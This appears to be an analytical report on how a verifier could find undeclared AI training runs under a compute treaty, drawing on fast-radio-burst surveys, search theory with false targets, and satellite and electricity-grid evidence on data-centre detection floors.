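Nobody has yet detected an alien transmitter, so fast radio bursts offer a better test of wide, shallow searches. CHIME, a fixed telescope in Canada, observes the whole northern sky every day as the Earth turns. *The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (Abbott, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,539 bursts from 3,641 sources, detected between July 2018 and September 2023. China's FAST telescope has nearly ten times CHIME's collecting area, but its field of view is about 3,000 times smaller. *The FAST Galactic Plane Pulsar Snapshot survey* (2023) reports that FAST had discovered ten fast radio bursts by September 2023.

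These totals exaggerate the difference because CHIME searches for bursts continuously and FAST does not. During its survey, FAST found about 0.0053 bursts per hour. At that rate it would find 46 in a year of non-stop observing, with a plausible range of 20 to 92. CHIME finds around 1,000 a year, which is between 10 and 50 times as many. *Probing the maximum energy of fast radio bursts using thousands of sources* (2026) credits CHIME's powerful signal processor and wide range of frequencies as well as its field of view.

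Simulations in *A Search for Fast Radio Bursts with the GBNCC Pulsar Survey* (2017) had already suggested that CHIME's wide field would let it find more bursts than any existing telescope, at a rate of 3 to 54 a day; the actual rate is about three a day.

A wide field of view does not guarantee detections. *An image-based blind search for Fast Radio Bursts* (Kemp, Tingay and colleagues, 2024) found no bursts in 88 hours of images from an Australian array. Each image covered 1,165 square degrees, ten times CHIME's field of view, but the search could detect only very bright bursts and used lower radio frequencies, where bursts may be rarer.

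### From a volume to a surface

The 3/2 law arises because looking deeper into space covers a larger volume. A satellite passes over all data centres at about the same height, so a faint site is small rather than distant, and α depends only on how many sites there are of each size.

Macquart worked out a similar case for sources at one fixed distance, such as those in a single galaxy. The cut-off is still α = 2, but geometry no longer ensures that α is below 2. Suppose a verifier spends a hundredth of the time on each place and covers a hundred times as many places. It finds ten times as many sites if α is 1, but a tenth as many if α is 3.

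If a signal weakens with the square of distance, the area a ground sensor covers is proportional to S^(−1), so α is 1 for sites spread evenly over flat land. The case for many brief measurements is therefore even stronger than in sky surveys.

A verifier using satellites would need to know the sizes of hidden sites. Counts of known data centres are only a rough guide, because an operator trying to avoid detection may choose a different size.

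The square-root law is also doubtful. Macquart notes that flaws in radio images may not average out like random noise, in which case sensitivity improves more slowly with time. The same is probably true of repeated photographs of a building. If the faintest detectable signal fell only as t^(−1/4), a wide, shallow search would find more than a deep one for any α below 4. Inspections may instead favour depth, because they probably reveal little until enough effort has gone into them.

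### When there is nowhere left to look

The formula for total detections assumes that the searcher can always move to another patch. But a country has a limited number of places with enough electricity for a large training run. Once the verifier has covered them all, it can only use additional effort to inspect the same places more closely.

When a survey has no new sky left to search, Macquart's rule is to divide the time equally among all the fields. With α = 3/2, doubling the observing time doubles the number of detections while there is new sky to cover, but raises it by only 68% once there is none. CHIME has already reached this point, because it covers all the sky it can see every day. It found more bursts partly by accepting weaker signals. Between 2018 and 2019, the team lowered the required signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 8.5, which would yield about 28% more bursts if α is 3/2.

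Returning to the same place can still help if the targets change. Macquart counts a second visit as equivalent to a new field once enough time has passed for new events to replace the old ones. Hidden runs that last a month would give a verifier new targets every month. For a hidden site that operates for years, a second look would only add sensitivity or catch something the first look missed by chance.

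### Counting finds and ruling out a violation

Astronomers want many sources and rarely mind which ones, so a survey that finds 1% of the bursts in the sky can be a great success. A 1% chance of detection is of very little use to a verifier who has to find the only forbidden run.

If a single run is equally likely to be anywhere, the expected number of finds equals the chance of finding it, so the same plan maximises both. But the verifier also needs that chance to be high, and it needs to detect runs just above the threshold as well as the largest ones. Maximising the number of finds can conflict with detecting the smaller runs. In Macquart's solution for sources at a fixed distance, if α is 1 and there are always more places to search, the plan that finds the most sources detects only those at least half as powerful as the most powerful. If the largest hidden site used 1 gigawatt, a verifier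 following that plan would miss every site below 500 MW.

Houston and colleagues also calculated how long a telescope that keeps scanning the sky would take to find one particular transmitter within its range. The transmitter's beam passes over the Earth only briefly, and the telescope must be looking in the right direction at the time, so the wait depends on the telescope's field of view. The wait ranges from 1.9 years for LASA to 590,000 years for Arecibo. Finding the transmitter in ten years requires a field of 170 square degrees. MFAA-250, with a field of 100 square degrees, would take about 17 years, even though it is expected to make 700 times as many detections per year as LASA. LASA is faster only for transmitters within 32 parsecs, and MFAA-250 can detect transmitters in about 5,000 times that volume.

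To rule out a violation, a verifier has to cover every place and be able to detect a run at the threshold in each one. Inspecting only a sample can miss many violators. If 28 of 10,000 sites were in violation, a verifier that inspected 1,000 sites at random, with a method that never misses, would still find none of the 28 about 5% of the time.

Croft's search covered nearly all the ordinary stars within 100 parsecs in its part of the sky, but it was too shallow to rule out much. At a typical star it could detect only a steady transmitter stronger than about 8×10¹⁷ watts, 80,000 times the strength that Houston and colleagues assumed. Many stars also produce natural radio flares that look like transmitters, so only 32,985 of the 210,191 stars were quiet enough for a detection of any strength to count as a possible transmitter. A verifier would have the same difficulty in an industrial region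 full of legitimate sites that use a lot of power.

A deep search can also miss events that happen outside its observing time. *A search for Fast Radio Bursts from globular clusters in M49* (2026) describes using the FAST telescope to search dense star clusters in a single galaxy, without finding any bursts. The result means only that no bright bursts occurred during the observations. Similarly, an inspection that finds no forbidden training may not show what the chips were doing the month before.

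Ruling out violations takes much more effort as the compute threshold falls. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate places, and one unit of effort in a place reveals any hidden site there of 10 MW or more. If a site's signal is proportional to its power use, the square-root law means that revealing a 1 MW site takes 100 units. If α is 3/2 and there are ten hidden sites above 10 MW, there are about 316 above 1 MW. A verifier with 1,000 units can search everywhere and find the ten largest sites, or search ten places thoroughly and find about three. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, which takes roughly 10 MW, the broad search finds every site that could break it. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the broad search misses 306 of the 316 sites that could break it, and the verifier would need 100,000 units to find them all.

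## False alarms, repeated looks and two-stage search

When violations are rare, a method with a high hit rate can still be nearly useless, because almost everything it flags is innocent. The value of a wide-area check to the verifier therefore depends as much on its false alarms, and on what happens after a flag, as on its hit rate.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose a country has 20,000 candidate sites, one of which is in violation. A wide-area check of all of them, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would probably flag that site, along with about 200 compliant ones. Each flagged site would then have only a 0.3% chance of being the one in violation.

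The check is still valuable if inspectors visit the sites it flags. With 200 inspections at a hit rate of 95%, they find the violator 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of the time. The true figure is nearer 55%, because the number of false alarms varies and sometimes exceeds 200. If they chose 200 sites at random instead, they would find the violator 200/20,000 × 0.95 = 0.95% of the time.

If the false-alarm rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the check flags 2,000 innocent sites. The inspectors can visit only a tenth of them, so the chance of finding the violator falls to 5.7%.

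The base-rate fallacy is judging a test without considering how rare its target is. It matters most when people have to check the flags by hand. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) looks at the automated screening of passenger records in the EU. It estimates from a survey that a false-alarm rate of 12.7% might be justifiable for air travel. At that rate, staff would have to check about 140,000 passengers a day.

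### The likelihood ratio

The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of sites, V the number of visits available, h and f the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the wide check, and d the hit rate of an inspection. With very few violators, the check flags about fN sites. If that is at least V, a flagged violator receives a visit with probability V/(fN), so:

P(two-stage search) = h × V/(fN) × d

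P(random inspection) = (V/N) × d

gain = h/f

The gain over random inspection is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is 60 in the first example and 6 in the second. A flag multiplies the odds that a site is hosting an undeclared run by the same ratio, so in the first example they rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 60 in 20,000.

The rule holds only while there are at least as many flagged sites as visits. Once inspectors can visit every flagged site, the chance of success is h × d, and reducing false alarms hardly helps. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would free 180 of the 200 visits, but using them on unflagged sites would raise the chance of success by only a third of a percentage point.

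Most checks have an adjustable threshold, such as how unusual a building's electricity use must be before an analyst flags it. Loosening the threshold raises both h and f, and usually lowers the ratio of h to f. The best setting flags about as many sites as the inspectors can visit, because a stricter one leaves inspectors idle and a looser one sends them to less suspicious sites.

Likelihood ratios multiply when two checks make independent errors. If a second check also has a ratio of 60, a site flagged by both has about a 15% chance of being guilty, though there is only a 36% chance that both checks flag the violator. But the errors may not be independent. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and continuous-process factories as sites that, like data centres, use power steadily day and night. Many also give off a lot of heat, so a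 thermal camera would probably flag some of the same innocent sites as the electricity data.

### False targets in search theory

Naval searchers have the same difficulty on the seabed. A sonar sweep picks up objects that could be wrecks or rocks (search theorists call the rocks "false targets"), and a slower vehicle with a camera has to visit each object.

Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2007), in *Optimal Discrete Search with Imperfect Specificity*, extended the theory of optimal search to sensors that raise false alarms. Under their rule, the searcher goes next to the place with the best chance of a detection relative to the effort that false alarms there will take. This can greatly change a verifier's priorities. Suppose an inspection takes as much effort as 50 weak checks, and two districts have 1,000 buildings each. If one weak check is one unit of effort, searching a district with a 1% false-alarm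 rate takes 1,000 units for the checks and 500 for the inspections. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the checks still take 1,000 units, but the inspections take 5,000. The second district would have to be four times as likely to contain the site before the verifier should search it first.

In *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, McCray (2017) ran more than 80,000 simulated searches to compare ways of dividing time between sweeping and identifying. In the standard case, the search area contained one target and about 17 false ones. Roughly ten of the false targets lay at random, and seven clustered around the real target like wreckage. The searcher had 200 units of time, and identifying a false target took 16 units on average, so identifying all of them would have taken longer than the whole search.

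A searcher who fixed the plan at the start found the target 51% of the time. Recalculating the plan at 16 points along the way raised this to 68%, and also using the finds so far to estimate where the wreckage lay raised it to 80%. The last improvement depends on false targets lying near the real one. Finding a refrigerated warehouse reveals little about where a hidden data centre is, so 68% is the more relevant result for a verifier.

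The time needed for each identification made a large difference. For the searcher who recalculated but did not estimate the wreckage's position, McCray's results were:

| Average time to identify a false target | Searches that found the target |
|---|---|
| 4 units | 84% |
| 8 units | 80% |
| 16 units | 68% |
| 32 units | 45% |
| 48 units | 37% |

(Identifying the real target took three quarters as long in each case.) Changing the average number of randomly placed false targets from 5 to 20 had no consistent effect, which McCray had not expected. A verifier might therefore gain more from faster inspections than from a modest cut in false alarms. However, a tenfold change in false alarms, as in the example of 20,000 sites, is well outside the range McCray tested.

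The theory also covers when to abandon an investigation. If a real target takes at least as long to identify as a false one, the searcher should usually finish each investigation before moving on. If real targets are quicker to identify, a long and fruitless investigation suggests a false target, and the searcher does better to leave and perhaps return later. The first case seems more likely for data centres, because a guilty operator has reason to stall, while an innocent one can show inspectors the freezers.

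A verifier could not settle the whole search plan in advance. Dobbie (1973), in *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*, showed that the best plan generally depends on how many false targets the searcher finds along the way. According to McCray, the only fully adaptive plan anyone had worked out by 2017 was Dobbie's, for two places and a single false target.

### Looking again

Repeating a cheap check gives the verifier more chances to catch a violator, but also more chances to flag an innocent site. The balance depends on how many flags trigger a visit. The table uses the earlier example of 20,000 sites, assuming that looks are independent and that each has a 60% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

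| Rule for sending inspectors | Hit rate | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of finding the violator with 200 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, one flag | 60% | 200 | 57% |
| Five looks, at least one flag | 99% | 980 | 19% |
| Five looks, at least two flags | 91% | 20 | 87% |
| Five looks, at least three flags | 68% | 0.2 | 65% |

Acting on any flag makes the search worse than a single look, because the inspectors cannot keep up. Requiring two flags before acting makes it much better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar rule to measurements of the current that chips draw, raising an alarm only when three of five consecutive time windows look suspicious.

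The number of looks need not be fixed either. In *Efficient Employment of Imperfect Search Sensors in Complex Environments*, Wilson (2009) developed a procedure in which the searcher examines every place, drops those that are too unlikely compared with the most likely one, and repeats until one is left. The searcher chooses an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%, and keeps looking until the risk is within that limit. The procedure requires known error rates and a target that does not react to the search. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also accumulate evidence over time, and their test detects most hidden runs within a day.

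All of these gains depend on errors being independent from one look to the next. If a check has a hit rate of 20% and its misses are independent, ten looks find the target 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If half of all targets instead sit in a permanent blind spot and the check detects the others 40% of the time, its average hit rate is still 20%, but ten looks find the target just under 50% of the time (0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰)).

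| Number of looks | Misses independent | Half the targets in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | just under 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The case for cheap repetition therefore depends more on whether misses are independent than on the hit rate. A trial with only one look at each test site cannot show which of the two columns applies. The verifier would have to check the same sites several times and see whether it keeps missing the same ones.

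The limited evidence on satellites suggests they have a blind spot for small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to measure a hit rate, but missing all of them is what we would expect if small sites lacked the features the classifier relied on.

Adding a different method may help where repeating the same one does not. Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. The benefit depends on how much the methods' blind spots overlap. Suppose the verifier replaces five of the ten looks with five looks by another method, which also detects half of all targets 40% of the time and never detects the rest. If both methods miss the same targets,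 the chance of success stays just under 50%. If their blind spots are unrelated, it rises to 71%, and if each method can detect exactly the targets the other cannot, it rises to 92%.

False alarms can also persist. If the same 200 warehouses look suspicious every time, requiring two flags clears none of them. Inspectors could visit each warehouse once and put it on a list of cleared sites, which would save later visits but also give an operator somewhere safe to install chips.

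### Finding a run before it ends

A verifier that wants to stop a run has to find it before training finishes. *Optimum Search for Objects Having Unknown Arrival Times* studies a similar problem in missile defence, where objects appear at random times and a detection is worth less the later it comes. In its model, the cost of each scan can include the cost of false alarms.

Catching a training run before it ends depends on the time between looks and the time from a flag to an inspector's arrival. If a run lasts L days and follow-up takes D days, only a look in the first L − D days leaves time to stop it. The table shows the chance of catching a run of 29 days, the time 10,000 H100s need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes that each look has a 60% chance of flagging the run, each inspection has a 95% chance of detecting it, misses are independent, the run starts at a random point in the schedule,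 and there are enough inspectors to visit every flagged site.

| Time between looks | Time from flag to inspection | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 36% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 78% |
| 10 days | 25 days | 23% |

Looking three times as often more than doubles the chance of success, but a slow follow-up cancels the gain. It also triples the number of false alarms each month, unless the same ones recur with each look, so the verifier may need more inspectors to keep the follow-up delay at ten days.

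The time spent on each suspect matters too. In *Search for a Malevolent Needle in a Benign Haystack*, Gaver, Glazebrook and Jacobs modelled an aircraft looking for one hostile boat among harmless ones. The hostile boat attacks after six hours on average. The crew decides how long to examine each boat, and has a 50% chance of judging it correctly after three minutes and a 90% chance after six. If the crew judges a boat to be hostile, the aircraft has to follow that boat until help arrives and cannot search in the meantime.

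With five harmless boats, the model's formula gives a 49% chance of stopping the attack if the crew spends three minutes on each boat, 63% for about seven minutes and 50% for half an hour. Crews that inspect too quickly waste time following harmless boats, while those that take too long on each boat run out of time. With 20 harmless boats, even the best inspection time gives only about a 49% chance of success. The model assumes that the crew keeps no record of the boats it has cleared. Gaver and colleagues note that a record could help a great deal if correct but do great harm if wrong.

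How long could a hidden run last? Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake a very long run. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Parshall estimates that T would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also assumes a two-year limit. Such a treaty would therefore give operators a reason to train for longer, which would give the verifier more time to find them.

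Finding a hidden site after the deadline still has some value, because the chips remain there after a run ends and finding them could prevent the next run. But the operator may already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

### A run spread over many sites

Parshall's paper applies two-stage search to a run divided among many small clusters in the United States. The wide check uses electricity data. A cluster of sixteen H100s and its cooling draw about 26 kW around the clock, which would stand out on a separate meter. Parshall assumes that an operator would instead hide each cluster behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. That leaves about 235,000 possible hosts, in a country with 5.9 million commercial buildings. Inspectors then visit these businesses at random until they find one cluster.

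The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The top row combines Rahman's estimate of the number of clusters with Parshall's number of hosts, and the other rows are Parshall's.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Hidden clusters of 16 H100s | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | about 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
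| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Enforcing the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would take three times as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, which is about 30,000 a year. Larger runs are easier to find because each extra cluster gives inspectors another chance to detect the run.

These figures assume that an inspection never misses a cluster. If inspectors recognised only half of the clusters, the verifier would need about twice as many visits. Small clusters could also be hidden at much larger businesses, which would raise Parshall's figure for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from 2,649 to 6,748 inspections a year. Raising the goal from 95% to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many inspections. Rahman also doubts that a regulator who found one cluster could always prove it was part of a larger run.

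Training faster would not help the operator much. Finishing in a fifth of the time takes five times as many clusters, which cuts the number of inspections needed to about a fifth. The verifier also has only a fifth of the time to do them, so the number of inspections needed per year stays about the same. This ignores the delay before each visit, which matters more in a short run.

### When breadth and depth compete

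Wide checks and inspections complement each other when the verifier cannot trade one for the other. For example, a state may already have satellite images, while a treaty allows it a fixed number of visits. Better images then make each visit more productive. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and aerial images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The nuclear test-ban treaty also pairs a worldwide sensor network with on-site inspections.

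They compete when both draw on one budget. Let an inspection cost as much as c wide checks. Checking one site and visiting it if flagged costs 1 + fc on average, and finds a violator there with probability hd. Inspecting the site directly costs c and finds a violator with probability d. The wide check is worth buying when it finds more per unit of cost:

hd/(1 + fc) > d/c, which simplifies to h − f > 1/c

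If an inspection uses as much of the budget as 50 checks, the hit rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by more than two percentage points. Both versions of the check in the 20,000-site example easily meet this condition, but they require different plans. With a budget of 30,000 units, the verifier can check every site once and have enough left for 200 inspections. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this plan succeeds 57% of the time.

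At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same plan succeeds only 5.7% of the time. Checking just 5,000 sites and visiting all 500 or so that are flagged would find the violator 14% of the time. Spending the whole budget on 600 random inspections would find the violator 2.9% of the time. When false alarms are common, checking many more sites than the verifier can follow up is a poor use of money, but some wide checking is still much better than none.

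Below a method's detection floor, the hit rate (h) equals the false-alarm rate (f), so h − f is zero and the wide check is not worth running, however little it costs.

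## What satellites and electricity data can find

The choice between breadth and depth therefore depends on how small a data centre real methods can detect. Two methods can cover a whole country: satellites, which need nobody's permission, and electricity records, which need the cooperation of the utilities that hold them. Published estimates of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect range from about 10 to 60 megawatts (MW), and electricity records become much less useful below 10 MW.

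### What a photograph from orbit shows

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses such images to study data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
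- backup generators, which stand in rows beside the building and may have exhaust stacks
- a substation, which connects the site to the grid (in the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a building)

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that a large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, not a data centre.

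FAS puts the minimum resolution for seeing these features at 50 centimetres per pixel, and the small fans on some chillers are visible only at better than 30. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which would cover about 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, compared with about 8,000 at 50 centimetres per pixel.

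Commercial satellite images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing an area the size of Texas once would cost about $10 million. A verifier could save money by using free images to look for cleared land and large new roofs, then buying sharp images of only those places.

Photographs of a finished building don't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. Photographs taken during construction can at most suggest how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and cite a 2024 estimate that the other kinds used more than 80% of data-centre electricity. Even a perfect search for data centres would therefore have flagged many sites with no AI chips.

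### Two sites under observation

FAS tested what optical images can add at two sites whose locations were already public. The first is a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms it, showing disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows foundations that were still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. (Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".)

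Analysts can therefore use satellite images to check a builder's claims, but the earliest Ajman image shows how hard it is to find a site without such claims. The image, taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that marked the site as a future data centre.

A verifier would have had many later chances to recognise it. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and the construction is visible for much of that time. A verifier may have no such chance with a smaller data centre in an existing building.

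The second site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a planned substation there. FAS assumed that another substation of about the same size had the same capacity, and the utility's later figures matched. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

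Images also revealed a breach of the rules at Colossus. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. This is a good precedent for checking a declared site against a visible limit, but not for finding an undeclared one. FAS concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones may look too much like other buildings.

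### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centres is the best public evidence on how many data centres a search can find. It lists 96 AI data centres, with enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI's catalogue started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the capacity delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* lists 75 sites by August 2026. The catalogue's share of worldwide capacity tripled over that period, even though the total also grew.

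Epoch usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, and then uses satellites to locate and measure it. For example, a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch's researchers looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Occasionally they find sites they were not looking for, as when they searched for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

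The 46% does not measure how often a search would find hidden sites. It may overstate that rate, because companies publicise many of their data centres and a violator would not. It may also understate it, because Epoch has not tried to search everywhere and concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States.

The catalogue also provides little information about sites near the detection floor. Its average site has 157 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 MW are missing and could together hold significant computing capacity.

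### Estimating power from fans

Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that there is often little other information about power. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how the capacity of a unit depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

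computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Judging by product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those other estimates, so errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

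The method also depends on recognising the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside, so a search that relied on visible fans could miss one however much power it used. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

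### From power to computing capacity

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz questioned how useful satellite images are for tracking computing capacity. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. FAS accepts that optical images cannot show the chips, but replies that the images can still confirm construction and support rough estimates of a site's capacity.

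Epoch's results largely answer the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The objection about chips still holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the first and third buildings at a Google site in Nebraska each have 79 MW of power, but that the first has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s and the third has that of 111,000. The difference comes from newer chips, and Epoch infers which chips are in each building from what Google owned when the building opened.

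This inference requires knowing who owns the site. A verifier who didn't know the operator would have to allow for both possibilities, and could misjudge the building's capacity by a factor of almost three. Epoch labels even its identification of the Omaha site's user "speculative". Epoch also has to infer when buildings started operating, and it estimated the first building's start date partly from the completion of its roof six months earlier.

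### Heat seen from space

Thermal cameras could give better evidence of when a site is working. They record heat instead of sunlight, so they can also take pictures at night. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Its pixels are 3.5 metres across, so the 2,000-square-metre building would fill about 160 of them.

SatVu (2025) had already released a thermal image at that resolution, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company's first satellite took the image before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promotes heat as a way to tell when a data centre starts operating. DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

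If this works as SatVu expects, a verifier could check whether a data centre that is supposed to be shut down has stayed cold. But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and an AI data centre of the same size might look much the same in a thermal image. The evidence so far also comes from known sites. For example, journalists published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, had created a patch of warmer ground. Nobody has yet publicly shown that a thermal satellite can search a region and pick out an unknown data centre.

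### The evidence for a floor at 10 MW

Attempts to automate the search go back at least to Buskirk's *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (2016), which describes software trained to recognise data centres in images from the American Landsat satellites. The 10 MW figure comes from the classifier described earlier, which Joshua Clymer released in 2025. It found every site above 10 MW and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten give the capacities of the four sites it missed as 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

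This is very little evidence. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would miss all four in one out of 16 such samples. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection floor could be anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis. The analysis shows that 10 MW sites can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report a false-alarm rate. In a country with 5.9 million commercial buildings, even a rate of 0.1% would flag 5,900 of them.

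Their physical explanation gives the floor more support. The visible equipment changes as a data centre gets smaller, and becomes more like the equipment on other buildings:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it appears in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers | Cooling towers serve 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres and 3% of smaller ones |
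| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers serve 3% of commercial buildings, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units serve 43% of commercial buildings |

Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an array of them beside a building of only 2,000 square metres would be unusual.

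The 10 MW site stands out because its cooling array is large relative to the building. Three per cent of several million buildings have a cooling tower, which is well over 100,000 buildings, many of them small. Central chillers are just as uncommon overall. A classifier would have to measure the array's size relative to the building, since checking only for a tower would flag far too many sites.

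Sharper images would not necessarily make smaller AI sites detectable. Aircraft can photograph a roof in centimetre detail and from an angle, if the country allows them into its airspace, but a clearer view of an ordinary chiller does not show whether it is cooling a hotel or a thousand AI chips.

Other researchers are less optimistic about finding 10 MW sites. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work above 50,000 chips, or about 60 MW by their figures. They consider a site with 5,000 H100s too small to find by its power use, since it draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. FAS mainly studies sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

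The estimates differ partly because they are for different tasks. Clymer's classifier had to recognise a data centre in an image. Scher and Thiergart consider whether a verifier could find one that a state wanted to keep secret, which is closer to the task in a treaty. The 10 MW floor is therefore better read as the smallest data centre that satellites can find in favourable conditions.

### Steady loads on the grid

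Electricity records offer a second way to search a whole country. A utility could search its customers' meter readings for the steady load of a data centre, which stands out because most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others.

A 10 MW load is easy to see, but many other sites have one. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. A satellite image would quickly rule out most of these. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

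The number of similar sites rises quickly as the load gets smaller. Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval) and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the first range was probably too low because their data lacked many Chinese and company-owned sites. These are the best available counts, but they are more than three years old and leave out much of the recent construction boom.

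With 200 visits, a verifier could cover between 15% and 60% of the world's data centres above 10 MW, but at most 2% of those above 0.1 MW. Declarations would shorten the list of sites to check, since the verifier would already know what many of them were. But at 0.1 MW the verifier would have to consider more than data centres, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with similar power use.

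These counts also show how steeply the number of sites rises as size falls, which was missing from the comparison with sky surveys. Between 10 MW and 0.1 MW, the count rises by a factor of 8 to 90. If it follows a power law, the exponent α is between about 0.4 and 1, and there would be 1,800 to 6,300 data centres above 1 MW. The exponent is well below the cut-off of 2, which favours a wide, shallow search, but only if hidden sites have a similar mix of sizes to the counted ones and looking for longer reveals fainter sites.

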